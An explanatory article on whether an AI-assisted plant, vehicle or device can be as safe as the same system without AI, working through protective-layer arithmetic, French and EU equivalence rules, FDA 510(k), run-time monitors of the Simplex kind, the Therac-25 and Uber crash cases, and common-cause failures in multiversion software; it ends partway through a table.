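# Is an AI-assisted system at least as safe as the same system without AI?

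## What the claim says and how safety is measured

An AI-assisted system is a plant, vehicle, clinic, network or command system in which artificial intelligence (AI) controls, advises on or monitors some of the work. Its baseline is the same system, doing the same job, without AI. Engineers, regulators and commentators disagree about whether an AI-assisted system can be as safe as its baseline. The disagreement matters most where a catastrophic failure is possible, meaning a rare failure whose harm is very large or irreversible.

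One side treats AI as one more unreliable component. Industry has long built dependable systems from valves that stick and people who get tired by putting independent protections around them, and this side sees a neural network that sometimes produces absurd outputs as a similar problem. Winther and Fredriksen (2025) argue in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* that an AI controller need not itself be safe if a separate safety function backs it up, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue similarly about AI in general. The other side replies that AI is opaque, fast and widely copied, that it changes how the people supervising it behave, and that all this weakens the protections the first side relies on.

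*Artificial intelligence is also a risk factor*, published by Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil, describes AI as a key resource that can help reduce risk but warns that it "may also do the opposite", especially in industries where major accidents are possible. In 2025 Havtil reminded companies that its existing rules on risk and barriers apply to AI too, because its staff were finding cases where companies managed the risks of AI poorly, as *Weak risk management of AI in high hazard industry* reports.

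The weak form of the claim is that engineers can make an AI-assisted system as safe as the same system without AI. The strong form is that AI adds no new catastrophic risk. The weak form concerns what good design and honest upkeep can achieve, so evidence from one well-documented plant strongly supports it for plants of that kind. The strong form covers every use of AI, including in badly run plants, so a single new catastrophic risk from AI refutes it. The weak form can therefore be true even if the strong form is false.

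### Hazards, layers and safe states

Most of the vocabulary comes from older industries. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), which governs changes to railways, defines a hazard as a condition that could lead to an accident, and risk as the frequency of harmful accidents together with the severity of the harm. A demand is an event that requires some protection to act, such as a temperature rising past its limit. A protective layer is anything that can stop a fault from becoming an accident, such as an alarm, an operator or an automatic shutdown. Each layer has a probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it fails when it has to work. A layer can fail months before anyone notices, because a shutdown valve that has rusted solid, for example, does no harm until a demand occurs.

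Redundancy means having more than one copy of a part, such as three identical thermometers instead of one. It protects against random breakage but does little against a design mistake, because every copy shares it. Diversity addresses design mistakes by giving the same job to different kinds of parts, such as a thermometer and a pressure gauge from another maker. Defence in depth uses successive layers of protection, so that an accident happens only if all of them fail.

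The last layer often works by moving the system into a safe state, which it can enter at any time and in which it does no serious harm. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of a failed train that stops, which delays the passengers but hurts nobody. An aircraft at cruising altitude has no equivalent safe state.

Bloomfield and Rushby also point to a weakness in treating a system as a list of layers, each with its own failure probability. Such a list leaves out unanticipated interactions between components that are each working correctly, which often cause complex systems to fail. They cite Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France flight 447 as examples, while acknowledging that a broken component sometimes starts the failure.

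### A reactor with two layers

A hypothetical chemical reactor makes its product in batches and gives off heat. About once in ten years, a fault such as a stopped cooling pump causes the temperature to start rising out of control. An alarm sounds, but the operator misses 1 alarm in 10. When that happens, an automatic shutdown should cut the feed and cool the vessel, but it fails 1 time in 100. If both layers fail, the reactor explodes.

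The accident rate equals the rate of demands multiplied by the chance that every layer fails:

accident rate = 0.1 upsets a year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 accidents a year

That is one accident every 10,000 years on average. The figures are invented, but the arithmetic is standard. Over a working life of 40 years, this reactor has about a 0.4% chance of exploding, and an industry with 1,000 such reactors should expect an explosion roughly every ten years.

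The second multiplication may not be valid. The last factor should be the chance that the shutdown fails *given that the operator has already missed the alarm*. This equals 1 in 100 only if the layers are independent, meaning that a failure in one doesn't make a failure in the other more likely. If the alarm and the shutdown both rely on the same broken sensor, the true figure could be far higher. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several layers, or several copies of a system, fail for the same reason.

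AI can lower one of these numbers while raising another. Suppose an AI controller runs the process more smoothly, so that upsets happen once in 20 years, but the operator, who now has less to do, misses 2 alarms in 10. Then 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.01 is still 0.0001, and the plant is exactly as safe as before. If the operator misses more alarms than that, the plant is less safe with the AI controller than without it. Each later section covers a change to one of these numbers or to the assumption of independence that justifies multiplying them.

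### Three meanings of "at least as safe"

Calling the reactor with AI "at least as safe" could mean that it causes no more expected harm per use (here, per batch), that AI makes no individual hazard worse, or that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is no higher. A small example shows that these three claims can differ.

In this example, the plant runs 500 batches a year. An explosion would kill 50 people. Ordinary accidents, such as falls and scalds, kill one worker every 20 years on average. Adding an AI system to plan the manual work halves the deaths from ordinary accidents, but the system's occasional faults make an explosion three times as likely.

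| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year, ordinary accidents | 0.050 | 0.025 |
| Chance of an explosion in a year | 1 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| Expected deaths a year, explosions | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| Expected deaths a year, total | 0.055 | 0.040 |
| Expected deaths per 10,000 batches | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Expected harm per batch falls by about a quarter, so the plant meets the claim under the first meaning. But the chance of catastrophe triples, so it fails badly under the third. A manager who tracked accidents for a decade would almost certainly see only the improvement.

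The first and third meanings can also conflict when AI increases output. At baseline, the chance of an explosion is 1 in 5 million per batch. Suppose AI improves that to 1 in 6 million but also lets the plant increase production from 500 to 1,000 batches a year. Each batch is safer, but the expected rate of explosions rises from one in 10,000 years to one in 6,000. It is fair to object that a plant with twice the output is no longer doing the same job, but cheaper and faster work is a large part of why companies buy AI.

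Under the second meaning, a new hazard counts as a hazard made worse. Suppose an AI system cuts explosions to one in 40,000 years but introduces a way for the plant to release toxic gas, also once in 40,000 years. The yearly chance of a catastrophe of either kind has halved, so the plant is at least as safe as before under the third meaning, but not under the second. Such a case would refute the strong form of the claim but not the weak form. Bloomfield and Rushby expect cases like this, and write that AI brings "entirely new hazards" where it takes over work that used to need human perception, language or judgment. An assessor who checks only the old plant's list of hazards will miss the new ones.

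Comparing averages makes sense for frequent, small accidents, but the average is a poor guide to catastrophes. This is because the usual remedy for a bad average is to learn from failures and improve, which Bloomfield and Rushby note does not directly apply when the harm is irreversible.

### The comparison in existing regulation

Regulators were asking whether new systems were at least as safe as old ones long before anyone proposed adding AI. French railways follow a principle called GAME ("globally at least equivalent"). It requires any new guided transport system, main line or metro, to offer a level of risk globally at least as good as that of any equivalent existing system (Boucault, 2018, *Mixing mainline and urban systems*).

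"Globally" lets a designer offset a weakness in one place with a strength in another. The French state's technical service for guided transport, STRMTG, limits this in its guide *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022). Designers may not offset a shortfall on collective accidents, such as derailments, collisions and fires, with gains on individual ones, such as a train striking a pedestrian. The reactor in the table would fail under this rule. The guide also gives no credit for passengers who switch from cars to the new line, since that would lower the standard for future lines. The baseline rises over time because the decree behind the guide takes account of progress in good engineering practice.

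France has since extended the principle to driverless road transport. Under STRMTG's *Guide d'application relatif au principe GAME pour les STRA* (2025), a reference system must have operated for at least two years with a good record and be of the same type as the new one. A developer therefore compares a driverless shuttle with another driverless shuttle, except for components that it shares with other kinds of transport. Where no comparable system exists, a dedicated safety study can replace the comparison. The comparison that the public probably imagines, between a machine and a human driver, therefore plays little part. The guide's passage on trade-offs does not repeat the ban on offsetting collective accidents against individual ones, though French law prohibits these vehicles from carrying dangerous goods, which rules out some of the worst cases.

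The European rail regulation allows three ways to show that a risk is acceptable: comparing the new system with a reference system, following a code of practice, or estimating the risk explicitly. The reference system must have proved acceptably safe in use and must still qualify for approval today. Its functions, interfaces, operating conditions and surroundings must resemble those of the new system. Where the two differ, the railway must show at least the same level of safety or add further measures. The European Commission also lists criteria for deciding whether a change is significant enough to need the full procedure. These criteria date from 2013 but fit AI well. They include novelty, complexity, inability to monitor the change over its lifetime, inability to go back to the old system, and the combined effect of earlier changes that each seemed too small to matter.

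In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears many medical devices by comparison. According to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification*, the maker must show that a device is "as safe and effective, that is, substantially equivalent" to a legally marketed device, called the predicate. The FDA uses this comparison only for devices of low to moderate risk. For high-risk devices, it wants an independent demonstration of safety and effectiveness, according to its *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process*.

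The weak point of the method is the predicate. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), both the FDA and the Supreme Court have said that a finding of equivalence establishes only that the new device is as safe as the old one. The report adds that in practice the process generally requires no evidence that a device is safe. The FDA, by contrast, describes its reviews of safety and performance data as comprehensive, and says it has removed 1,758 devices from use as predicates since 1976, 84% of them since 2012. Those removals are to the agency's credit, but they also show that equivalence is good evidence of safety only if the predicate is itself safe.

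For AI systems, the safety of the baseline is often unclear. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It observes that developers often argue an AI system is "no worse than baseline" when the baseline is a human or automated system that nobody formally certified. A real plant may never have measured a number like the operator's 1 in 10 in the reactor example.

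### How much confidence "no worse" needs

Even with a well-measured baseline, being fairly sure that the new system is no worse turns out to buy surprisingly little. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, put the idea into mathematics. Suppose the old system's probability of failure on demand is known to be *p*, and an assessor has confidence *c* that the new system's is no higher. With probability *c* the new system fails at most as often as the old one. With probability 1 − *c* it is worse, and nothing in the assessor's evidence limits how much worse, so a cautious assessor has to allow that it might fail every time. The expected probability of failure could then be as high as

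*c* × *p* + (1 − *c*) × 1

Suppose new software replaces the reactor's old shutdown system, which fails 1 time in 100. If an assessor is 90% sure that the software is no worse, and assumes that it always fails if it is worse, the failure probability is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1, or about 0.11. The accident rate then rises from one in 10,000 years to about one in 900. At 99% confidence, it is about one in 5,000 years. Even with complete certainty, the assessor could claim only that the new system is as safe as the old one, not safer. These are worst cases, and evidence from testing can improve on them. But even a small doubt greatly raises the estimated accident rate, and the doubt may not be small for software that nobody fully understands.

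An engineer can avoid most of this by leaving the old protection in place and adding to it. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) considers a safety system that gains an independent monitor that can trigger the safety action by itself. The enlarged system fails dangerously only when both the old system and the monitor fail, so its probability of failure on demand cannot be higher than the old system's. The engineer can conclude this without knowing either probability. The paper allows for unlikely cases in which an added safety element makes the system less safe, and suggests judging their likelihood by how often they have happened before.

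## How AI can be added while the old protections stay in place

The strongest engineering case that AI need not make a dangerous system less safe starts with leaving the old protections unchanged. Winther and Fredriksen present adding AI as an upgrade to an existing plant. They point out that companies usually want AI for reasons other than safety, so simpler equipment can still handle accident prevention. In a car, for example, AI can run the adaptive cruise control while radar and a few fixed rules handle emergency braking. If the AI misjudges a gap, the braking system can still prevent a collision.

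### A plant with a separate shutdown

The imaginary reactor suits this approach because its automatic shutdown works separately from the controller that runs each batch. Winther and Fredriksen would keep the shutdown and the old controller, and add an AI controller and a run-time monitor. The monitor is simpler and better understood than the AI, watches it while it runs, and can take control from it.

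A control system works in short cycles, reading the sensors and then setting the valves and pumps. In every cycle, the monitor selects either the AI or the old controller to run the next one. It bases the selection on the state of the process, such as its temperature and pressure, and ignores the AI's commands. This lets the AI do something unusual, because the monitor switches to the old controller only if the process starts to go wrong. If the monitor checked commands against rules instead, it would reject any command that broke them, even one that was better than anything the rules allowed.

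Before the upgrade, the plant's engineers had to show that the shutdown was reliable enough and that the control system could not interfere with it. After the upgrade, they also have to show that the AI and the monitor cannot interfere with it. The design is attractive because they don't have to show anything about how the neural network works internally. Winther and Fredriksen conclude that "safety will be as before", and that the AI could even keep learning while it runs the plant.

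Ruling out interference takes some care. An AI controller could wear out a cooling valve that the shutdown system also needs by adjusting it thousands of times a day, or it could flood a shared network with messages. But engineers already had to look for these kinds of problems before anyone added AI.

### A plant whose controller is its only protection

Suppose instead that the reactor has no separate shutdown, and the old controller itself prevents explosions by cutting the feed when the vessel gets too hot. Adding AI now takes the process out of the hands of the only thing that kept it safe. Winther and Fredriksen think an upgrade is still possible in many such plants, if the engineers can support three claims:

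1. The monitor detects that the process is leaving its permitted bounds, and hands it to the old controller before it becomes unsafe.
2. The old controller, once it has control, can keep the process out of an unsafe state.
3. Neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old controller fail.

Showing that the old controller can serve as a backup is harder than it seems, because its good record is weak evidence of how well it will do in that role. It may have run the reactor for twenty years without an accident, but it controlled every batch from the start and rarely let the process come close to danger. As a backup, it takes over only when something is going wrong, in conditions that the AI has created and that the old controller may never have handled. The engineers therefore need new evidence from analysis, simulation or tests.

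Winther and Fredriksen prefer the plant with a separate shutdown. Without one, they write, how fast the process can change matters most, because the monitor must have time to switch.

### When the monitor has to switch

Engineers call this combination of monitor and backup run-time assurance. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, in which a complex controller does the work and a simple, proven one stands by. Lui Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with two programs that sort a list, a fast one that is unproven and a slow one that is proven correct. A small checker prevents the fast program from adding, deleting or altering any item, and confirms that the finished list is in order. If the list is wrong or late, the slow program sorts it instead, so the user always gets a correct list however bad the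 fast program is.

There may be no way to tell whether a command to a reactor or an aircraft is the right one, so Simplex allows a command only if it leaves the system in a state the simple controller could still handle. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight-control software is new and elaborate. A secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747, which had been in service for over 25 years, and the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that this controller can manage.

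The difficult part is deciding when to switch to the backup. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't crashed, but braking can no longer prevent a crash. The paper distinguishes the states in which nothing bad has happened from the smaller set in which the backup can still keep the system safe. The monitor must switch before the system leaves that smaller set.

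In the reactor, suppose the vessel must stay below 200°C and the old controller's emergency cooling takes two minutes to have any effect. If the temperature is rising by 2 degrees a minute, it will climb another 4 degrees after the switch, so switching at 195°C is early enough. At 5 degrees a minute it will climb another 10, and 195°C is too late. The monitor must therefore read the rate of rise as well as the temperature, and switch before

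temperature + (rate of rise × delay)

reaches 200°C. At 30 degrees a minute, it would have to switch at 140°C. If the reactor normally runs at 150°C, that is before anything has gone wrong, and no monitor of this kind can protect it. A real runaway reaction also speeds up as it heats, so the true margins would have to be wider.

One way to decide when to switch from the AI controller to the backup is to simulate the backup and switch while it can still keep the process within bounds. This is safer than simulating the AI controller a little way into the future and switching if the simulated process goes out of bounds. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that with the second method, inertia and delay may leave the backup unable to recover by the time it gets control. Both methods depend on an accurate model of the process, and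 an error in the model can invalidate the guarantee.

The monitor also needs a rule for handing control back to the AI. If it does so as soon as the temperature drops, the two controllers may alternate every few seconds, which wears out equipment. Some systems keep the backup in charge until a fixed condition is met or a person has checked what happened.

Hobbs and colleagues describe an example of run-time assurance in which a human, rather than an AI, was flying. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out during a tight turn over Arizona, and the aircraft lost more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds. An automatic system, which compared the aircraft's predicted recovery path with a map of the terrain, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system needed no information about the pilot, so the same method could protect an aircraft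 from a faulty autopilot.

False alarms nearly always limit what such a system can do. During the F-16 system's development, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch it off. Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, and they gave pilots an off switch. They also aimed for it to act only in the last 1.5 seconds when recovery was possible, after an alert pilot would already have pulled up. A monitor must act late enough that people tolerate it and early enough that it works. A slow chemical process leaves plenty of time between those limits, but a fast one may leave none.

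Simplex is decades old, but engineers still recommend it for AI. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes it because design, testing and verification cannot guarantee that a system will meet only situations its designers anticipated. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies it to two systems that use deep learning, but notes that engineers must design a new switching rule for each use.

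### Guarding AI or trusting it

All these designs assume that the AI will sometimes fail, and they surround it with something better understood. Bloomfield and Rushby contrast this with trying to make the AI itself trustworthy through careful training, fine-tuning, internal guardrails and testing. A company using the first approach has to show that the surrounding protection works, while one that relies on the AI itself has to show that the AI will hardly ever fail dangerously. That is much harder, because nobody understands in detail how a large neural network produces its outputs, and testing alone cannot reveal very rare failures.

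Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) go further in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, calling the alignment of opaque AI systems "an intractable problem" and urging engineers to build systems that use AI safely instead. This claim is stronger than their argument requires, because guarding can be the better basis for a safety case even if training makes AI much more reliable. They accept in their longer report that both approaches have merit and that real systems mix them. Hobbs and colleagues likewise say that engineers who use run-time assurance still need some confidence in the main controller.

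Guarding works best when a conventional device can check the condition that safety depends on. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, an AI-controlled drone is safe as long as it stays inside a certain block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can locate the drone, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back at the boundary. Engineers can prove a good deal about both, so they can make a strong claim about the whole system while assuming almost nothing about the AI.

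### Why an added layer cannot make the old one worse

Salako and colleagues argue that adding an independent monitor can remove failures without adding any, because the enlarged protection fails only on demands that the old shutdown would also have failed on.

The reactor's combined protection still fails 1 time in 100 if the monitor is useless, and 1 time in 200 if the monitor catches half of the demands that the shutdown misses.

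The argument holds only if the monitor can trigger the safety action but never block or delay it. The old shutdown must also work exactly as well as it did before. That condition would fail if the monitor overloaded a power supply it shared with the shutdown, or if the plant's managers tested the shutdown less often because they now had a monitor. Finally, the same demands must occur with the same probabilities before and after the change.

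Adding a monitor to a plant probably doesn't change the demands on the old protections, but adding an AI controller probably does, because the controller runs the process and so affects which upsets happen and how often.

### What happens if AI causes more upsets

Suppose the reactor keeps its alarm, its operator and its shutdown exactly as they were, but the AI controller raises the number of upsets from 0.1 to 0.5 a year. The operator still misses 1 alarm in 10 and the shutdown still fails 1 time in 100. The accident rate becomes

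0.5 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0005 accidents a year

or one in 2,000 years instead of one in 10,000. An untouched shutdown has not kept the plant as safe as it was, because it now has to work five times as often.

Every shutdown that the AI triggers is a demand on the safety function, and on each demand the shutdown might fail. Winther and Fredriksen describe unexpected AI behaviour that triggers the safety function as a reliability problem, because a plant that keeps shutting down loses production, but it can also affect safety. Their claim that safety will be as before holds for the quality of the shutdown itself, but it holds for the accident rate only if the number and kind of demands stay the same. They also leave out the interaction between people and AI, so the operator's 1 in 10 is a further assumption.

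Their design includes a remedy, because the monitor can return the process to the old controller before the alarm sounds. If the old controller catches nine in ten of the 0.5 upsets a year, only 0.05 a year reach the operator. The accident rate then falls to 0.00005 a year, or one in 20,000 years, which is half the baseline.

That result is optimistic. When the old controller ran the plant alone, it failed to prevent 0.1 upsets a year, from causes such as a stopped cooling pump. There is no obvious reason it would handle a stopped pump better now. If it can catch only the 0.4 extra upsets a year that the AI causes, and it catches nine in ten of those, 0.04 a year remain on top of the original 0.1.

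| | Upsets a year that reach the alarm | Average time between accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.10 | 10,000 years |
| AI, no monitor | 0.50 | 2,000 years |
| AI, old controller catches 9 in 10 of all upsets | 0.05 | 20,000 years |
| AI, old controller catches 9 in 10 of the extra upsets only | 0.14 | about 7,100 years |

In the last case the plant is less safe than it was without AI, even though the monitor is good and the shutdown system is unchanged. To make the plant safer than before, the AI must prevent some of the upsets that used to happen, perhaps by detecting a failing pump early. In this case it would have to prevent four in ten of them just to match the earlier level of safety.

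The kinds of upset that reach the shutdown matter as well as their number. Salako and colleagues write a system's probability of failure as an average over different types of demand, weighted by how common each type is. Suppose the reactor's shutdown fails 5 times in 1,000 when the temperature rises slowly and 55 times in 1,000 when it rises fast. If nine upsets in ten are slow, the average is 1 in 100. If the AI handles slow upsets so well that half of the remaining upsets are fast, the average rises to 3 in 100, even though the shutdown itself hasn't changed.

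Upsets are common enough to count. A company with 100 of these reactors would see about 10 upsets a year without AI and 50 with it, so it would notice the problem within a year or so, long before it could learn anything from explosions. Nuclear plants already limit demands on the emergency shutdown. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, they usually place a limitation system between the ordinary controls and the shutdown. This system brings the plant back within safe bounds while keeping it running, so most demands never reach the shutdown. In the upgraded reactor, the monitor and the old controller do the same job.

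### Where guarding becomes difficult

A guard is simplest to build when it can put the system into a safe state. The reactor has such a state, but an aircraft in flight does not, so its backup must keep flying it. Hobbs and colleagues describe partial substitutes, such as having an aircraft circle safely or a spacecraft wait in orbit, but fuel limits how long an aircraft can circle. The backup must also do enough of the AI's job. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for Britain's nuclear regulator, says a conventional backup is probably impossible for many AI functions, because companies turn to AI for tasks that conventional software cannot do. The backup is then usually a person, whose performance is a separate question.

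This objection is weaker for process control than for tasks such as recognising objects. The reactor had a conventional controller before it had AI, and a backup only has to keep the process safe, even if it wastes material or spoils the batch. But Adelard points out that in both cases, the tighter the bounds a monitor enforces, the more of the AI's benefit is lost.

Shared sensors are another weakness, and one of several ways layers can fail together. If the AI and the monitor both read the same thermometer and it sticks at 150°C, the AI will overheat the vessel and the monitor will not react. A wrong reading can even make a guard dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues note that after a navigation failure, the F-16 system might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so its designers added checks that disable it when its inputs look faulty.

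The hardest cases are those where the guard needs AI to perceive the world. A self-driving car can carry a conventional program that checks every planned manoeuvre against the laws of motion and a safe following distance. But that program relies on a picture of the road that a neural network builds from camera, radar and laser data. If the network misses a pedestrian, the program will approve a path that would hit her. Bloomfield and Rushby classify such a system as unassured, no matter how thoroughly engineers have verified the checking program.

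One option is a simpler guard with its own sensors, like the automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars. It can detect that something is ahead without identifying it, so it may brake hard for a cardboard box. Its protection is also narrow. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which current systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but ineffective against sideways collisions at intersections.

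Bloomfield and Rushby would therefore put a second AI system between the main one and the emergency brake, with different perception software and a simpler task. If the main system classifies an object as a harmless box, the second might classify it as unidentified and change lanes early, so that the emergency brake rarely has to act. They claim only modest confidence in this middle layer and rely on the brake for the strong guarantee. This is sensible, but the guarantee covers only accidents that braking can prevent. A company can also make the driving task easier, for instance by running a driverless shuttle on its own fenced track, where the shuttle doesn't need sophisticated perception.

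### Two machines that lost their old protections

Everything so far depends on keeping the old protections. The Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine from the 1980s, shows what can happen when a manufacturer does not keep them. It contained no AI, but its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), used software for much of the work that hardware had done before. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the case in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

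The Therac-25 could treat patients with a beam of electrons or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a far stronger electron beam at a metal target. If the strong beam fired while the target was out of position, the patient received an enormous overdose. The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to guard against such errors. The manufacturer, AECL, did not carry all of these over to the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 massively overdosed six people, several of whom died.

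In two of the accidents, at a clinic in Texas, the operator quickly corrected the treatment type on the screen, and the software failed to update all the machine's settings. Users later discovered that the Therac-20's software contained the same error. Students at the University of Chicago had been triggering it for years by entering data in unusual ways, but the Therac-20 had kept its hardware protection, so the error only blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers. The same error was lethal only on the machine without that protection, which is about as close to a controlled experiment as accident history offers.

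AECL's safety analysis had put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, but Leveson and Turner could find no justification for that figure. An estimate that low makes an interlock seem not worth its cost. The subset argument did not apply to the Therac-25 because AECL had removed a layer of protection, so the new machine could fail on demands that the old one would have handled safely.

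Uber's self-driving test car, which did use AI, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg on the evening of 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the crash, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, and it never correctly predicted that she would cross in front of the car.

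Uber had also programmed the car to wait one second after detecting a hazard before emergency braking, because it was worried about false alarms. After that second, the car could no longer avoid her within its braking limits. For that situation, Uber had designed the software to sound an alert and slow down gradually, not to brake hard to soften the impact. The car hit her at 39 miles an hour.

Other layers could have made up for these faults. The car, a Volvo, came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, the kind of simple guard that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. Uber switched these systems off whenever its own software was driving. According to Streetsblog, a transport news site, Uber said that Volvo had designed the car for a human driver and that its braking was not compatible with Uber's system at the time. Fortune (2019) reported that, less than five months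 before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one. The driver in this car was watching a video on her phone. The NTSB found that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force if she had been paying attention.

The NTSB concluded that switching off Volvo's systems without fully replacing them had "removed a layer of safety redundancy", and it said the same of removing the second driver. An engineer who defends the weak form of the claim can fairly reply that Uber did not keep the old protections in place, so the crash is not evidence that adding AI while keeping them fails. But the crash does show how a company can come to give them up. Two automatic braking systems in one car can conflict, a second driver costs money, and each decision may look reasonable by itself. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in its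 cars and made Volvo's warning and braking systems available while its own software was driving, so the incompatibility could have been fixed earlier.

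## Whether the protective layers fail together

AECL and Uber removed protective layers. Even when a company keeps every layer, they can all fail at once, either because one event disables them all or because none of them can handle the situation.

Suppose that 1 in 100 of the reactor's upsets begins with sludge building up inside the vessel. The sludge slows the cooling, and it also insulates the thermometers, so neither the alarm nor the shutdown responds to the heat. Every one of these upsets ends in an explosion. In the other 99, the operator still misses 1 alarm in 10 and the shutdown still fails 1 time in 100. The accident rate becomes

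0.1 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0011 accidents a year

or one in about 900 years, eleven times the baseline. A technician who tested the shutdown on a clean vessel would notice nothing wrong, and would still measure 1 failure in 100.

Sludge now causes about nine in ten accidents, so improving the existing layers achieves little. A shutdown ten times as reliable would cut the accident rate by only 8%. Adding a third layer helps a lot if sludge doesn't affect it. A disc that bursts under pressure and vents the vessel would reduce accidents to about one every 9,100 years, even if it failed 1 time in 10. If the third layer failed equally often but relied on the same thermometers, there would still be about one accident every 1,000 years. This is the main argument for physically separate layers that contain no AI and work on a different principle.

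Protective layers can share many sources of failure. A contractor may calibrate two sensors with the same faulty instrument, or one supplier may ship two valves with the same bad seal. With AI, layers can also share training data. If an AI controller and an AI monitor were both trained on plant records in which no runaway began with contaminated raw material, both may classify such a runaway as normal. Engineers can look for shared parts and remove them. Layers with no part in common can still fail on the same occasions, and this is harder to deal with. The best evidence that it happens comes from software.

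### Twenty-seven programs with mistakes in common

To get diversity in software, engineers proposed having separate teams each write a version of a program from the same specification. All the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority answer. If three versions each fail once in 1,000 runs, and fail independently, a majority of them will be wrong about 3 times in a million.

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reports the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Working separately from the same specification, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases to qualify. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million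 more cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already passed several million tests.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. Eight programs failed at once on two of the cases. Programs from different universities also failed on the same cases, so a shared teacher doesn't explain the joint failures.

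Several students made the same mistakes in mathematics. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false in borderline cases because a computer stores numbers with limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the shared mistakes.

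The programs were short, they all solved the same problem, and most of the students who wrote them had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded that voting may deliver less reliability than the theory of independence predicts, not that it is useless. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it.

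### Why separate work produces shared failures

The students never conferred, so it may seem odd that their programs failed together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain it with a simple model. Imagine everyone who might have written the program. For each possible input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the share of these people whose program would fail on it. The average of θ over all inputs, called *p*, is the chance that one randomly chosen program fails on a random input. Two programs chosen independently both fail on input *x* with probability θ(*x*)², and averaging that over all inputs gives

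chance that both fail = *p*² + variance of θ

The variance measures how much the inputs differ in difficulty. It is zero only if every input is equally hard, and multiplication is correct only in that case. Otherwise the probability that the programs fail together is higher than *p*², because most of the failures occur on the hard inputs.

The same reasoning applies to a person and a machine. Take the shutdown from the previous section, which failed 5 times in 1,000 in slow upsets and 55 times in 1,000 in fast ones, with one upset in ten fast. Suppose the operator also finds fast upsets harder, and misses 5 alarms in 100 in slow upsets and 55 in 100 in fast ones. The operator's average is still 1 in 10. But the chance that both fail is

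0.9 × 0.05 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0033

instead of 0.001. Accidents become more than three times as frequent, although both averages are unchanged and no single fault connects the operator to the shutdown.

Eckhardt and Lee calculated how much shared failures could reduce the benefit of voting among several versions of a program. In one of their examples, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and the average program fails 2 times in 10,000. A majority vote among five versions then reduces failures about a hundredfold, but if the versions failed independently, the reduction would be more than a hundred-thousandfold. Reaching one failure in a billion takes 17 versions, instead of the 5 that would be enough under independence. In their model, adding versions can even make an error more likely. This happens on any input that more than half of all programmers would get wrong,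 because the majority vote will usually be wrong there too.

Their formula assumes that all the programs come from the same pool of programmers. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller extended it to versions developed by deliberately different methods, and showed that using different methods lowers the chance of joint failure. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the two versions can fail together less often than if their failures were independent. Suppose fast upsets are so conspicuous that the operator misses only 1 alarm in 100 during them, but 11 in 100 during slow ones. The average is again 1 in 10.

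| Reactor | Chance that operator and shutdown both fail | Average time between accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Independent layers | 1.0 in 1,000 | 10,000 years |
| Fast upsets hard for both | 3.3 in 1,000 | about 3,100 years |
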